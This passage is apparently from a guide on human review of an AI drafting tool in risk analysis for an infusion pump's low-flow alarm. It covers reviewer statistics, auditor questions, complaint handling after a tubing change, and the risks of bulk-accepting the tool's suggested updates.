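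> This analysis covers pump software 5.2 and version 8 of the alarm requirement, including infusions at 1 mL per hour and what happens after a blockage clears. An engineer, an intensive-care nurse and a usability specialist listed hazards separately on 4 March, before anyone opened the AI draft. The drafting tool (model version and prompt template recorded in the file) produced 100 rows without access to their lists, and the quality specialist merged the results. The company has validated the tool for this use. Reviewers accepted 52 of the tool's rows, edited 21, merged 15 into other rows and rejected 12. To find omissions, they compared the lists, searched three years of complaints and followed a nurse through a syringe change. They added four rows, including the dose released when a nurse opens the clamp. We estimate the risk from a late alarm at 1 in 2.5 million low-flow infusions, against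 a limit of 1 in a million. P1 is an estimate, because nobody has counted how often clamps stay shut. We can't show that the hazard list is complete. Management accepts the overall residual risk. We will reopen the analysis if the tubing changes or if, within a year, more than six complaints describe an alarm later than 15 minutes at low flow. The author, technical reviewer, clinical reviewer, quality approver and management representative have each signed, with printed name, date, time and the meaning of the signature.

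The limit of six complaints comes from the risk estimate. With the control in place, P1 is 1 in 50,000, so 300,000 low-flow infusions a year should produce about six late alarms. Nurses will not report all of them, so even six complaints would suggest that late alarms are more frequent than estimated. Setting the limit in advance prevents the team from explaining away each complaint as an isolated case.

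An auditor could test the statement with these questions:

| Question | Convincing evidence | Weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which arrangement did the team use? | The specialists' lists have earlier times than the first opening of the draft | "A human was in the loop" |
| How did the team look for omissions? | A record of each search and what it added | "Everyone read the draft carefully" |
| Why is P2 1 in 50? | The clinician explains which patients tolerate the gap and why | The quality manager answers for the clinician |
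| Who confirmed the rejection of serious hazards? | A second specialist's name and reason | The tool's confidence score |
| Did the company validate this version for this use? | The version in the draft matches the validation record | A certificate from the vendor |
| What would make the team reopen the analysis? | A limit and a person who checks it | "We review the file every year" |

The auditor should ask about the arrangement first, because it affects how far the other answers can be relied on. If the nurse read the AI draft on Monday and wrote her "separate" list on Tuesday, the team used the AI-first arrangement in Siddique's scheme, even if the statement describes it differently. The auditor should also talk to the signers, because a five-minute conversation with the nurse may reveal more about the clinical review than her signature does.

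### Complaints after approval

Suppose that in the first six months after release, nine hospitals complain that the alarm sounded more than 15 minutes after a blockage at 1 mL per hour. The estimate predicted about three such events in that time. If the estimate were right, nine or more would occur in only about 0.4% of six-month periods.

The company first has to deal with the complaints. eCFR's *Control of records* requires it to keep records of how it reviewed, evaluated and investigated complaints about a possible failure to meet specifications. It may skip an investigation if it has already investigated a similar complaint, but it must record why. A drafting tool might match all nine complaints to an old one about a late alarm and suggest closing them. A person should check whether the old case involved the same flow rate, software and tubing. If a late alarm may have contributed to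 a serious injury, the company must also consider reporting it to FDA without waiting for the updated risk analysis.

An engineer investigates and finds that the supplier has changed the tubing. The new tubing is softer and takes up 0.35 mL before the alarm sounds, instead of 0.2 mL. At 1 mL per hour, the delay is therefore 21 minutes instead of 12.

In the process that Gangopadhyay and colleagues propose, new complaints lead the tool to retrieve the linked hazards, controls, tests and earlier reviewer decisions. The tool then suggests updates, which experts must review and approve again. For the pump, the results might look like this:

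| Linked item | Tool's suggestion | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Late alarm at low flow | Raise P1 from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 17,000, based on nine complaints in 150,000 infusions | Reopen. The engineer thinks P1 is much higher |
| Dose released by the opened clamp | No change | Reopen. The dose has grown from 0.2 to 0.35 mL, and the clinician must assess it again |
| Test of the low-flow alarm | Passed, no change | Repeat. The old test used the old tubing |
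| False alarms at low flow | No change | Reopen if the team lowers the threshold again |
| Air detector | Update the document reference | Approve without a new technical review |
| Overall residual risk | No suggestion | Reopen. One risk now exceeds its limit |

The tool calculated P1 correctly. Multiplying it by a P2 of 1 in 50 gives a risk of 1.2 in a million, slightly above the limit. But the engineer knows that with the new tubing, the alarm no longer sounds within 15 minutes when someone leaves the clamp shut. The original P1 of 1 in 2,000 probably applies again wherever hospitals use that tubing, which would make the risk 1 in 100,000, ten times the limit. Someone who didn't understand the cause would not see that the complaints had captured only a small part of the problem.

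Management has to decide whether hospitals need a warning or different tubing before a permanent correction is ready. If the team changes the alarm threshold again, the company has to assess and approve that as a new design change before release.

The team can reopen only the affected rows instead of starting the whole analysis again. The author and the technical and clinical reviewers sign for those rows, the quality approver confirms that the team found all of them, and management judges the overall risk again. The old version stays in the file with its signatures, so that readers can see what the company believed at the time. For the European file, Team-NB asks for complete test reports rather than old reports with amendments, so the repeated alarm test needs its own full report.

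### Accepting updates in bulk

Suppose the tool suggests 40 updates, 36 of which only correct document references. The quality specialist checks the first ten, finds nothing wrong and clicks "accept all".

The other four are the first four items in the table. The analysis now contains a P1 that is too low, a new approval of the old dose, and a test shown as current although nobody has tested the new tubing. "No change" is the most dangerous of these suggestions because it looks as if someone assessed the row and found it still correct. The overall residual risk stays closed because the tool never suggested reopening it. Next time, the tool may retrieve these approvals as earlier reviewer decisions and use them as evidence.

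21 CFR Part 11 does not prevent someone from approving many updates at once. A person who signs several records in one continuous session must enter both a user name and a password for the first signature, but only one component, such as the password, for the rest. One signature can also cover a whole document. If one person approved 40 updates at 4:02 p.m., the audit trail would record that accurately, but the record would be more useful for a later investigation than for protecting patients.

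FDA's approach to labels is a useful model for the 36 simple updates. FDA allows automatic readers to check labels, but a person must then examine a representative sample, because these devices have missed errors that led to recalls. Sampling works for updates that all make the same kind of correction, but not for the four that concern a probability, a dose, a test and a possible side effect of the correction, because checking one of these reveals nothing about the others.

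The tool should therefore separate the two groups and disable "accept all" for any row that involves serious harm, including rows marked "no change". If three specialists spend 10 minutes on each of the four important updates, the work takes two person-hours. Someone should also compare the tool's suggestions with the full list of serious hazards, because a row with a missing link will not appear among the 40.
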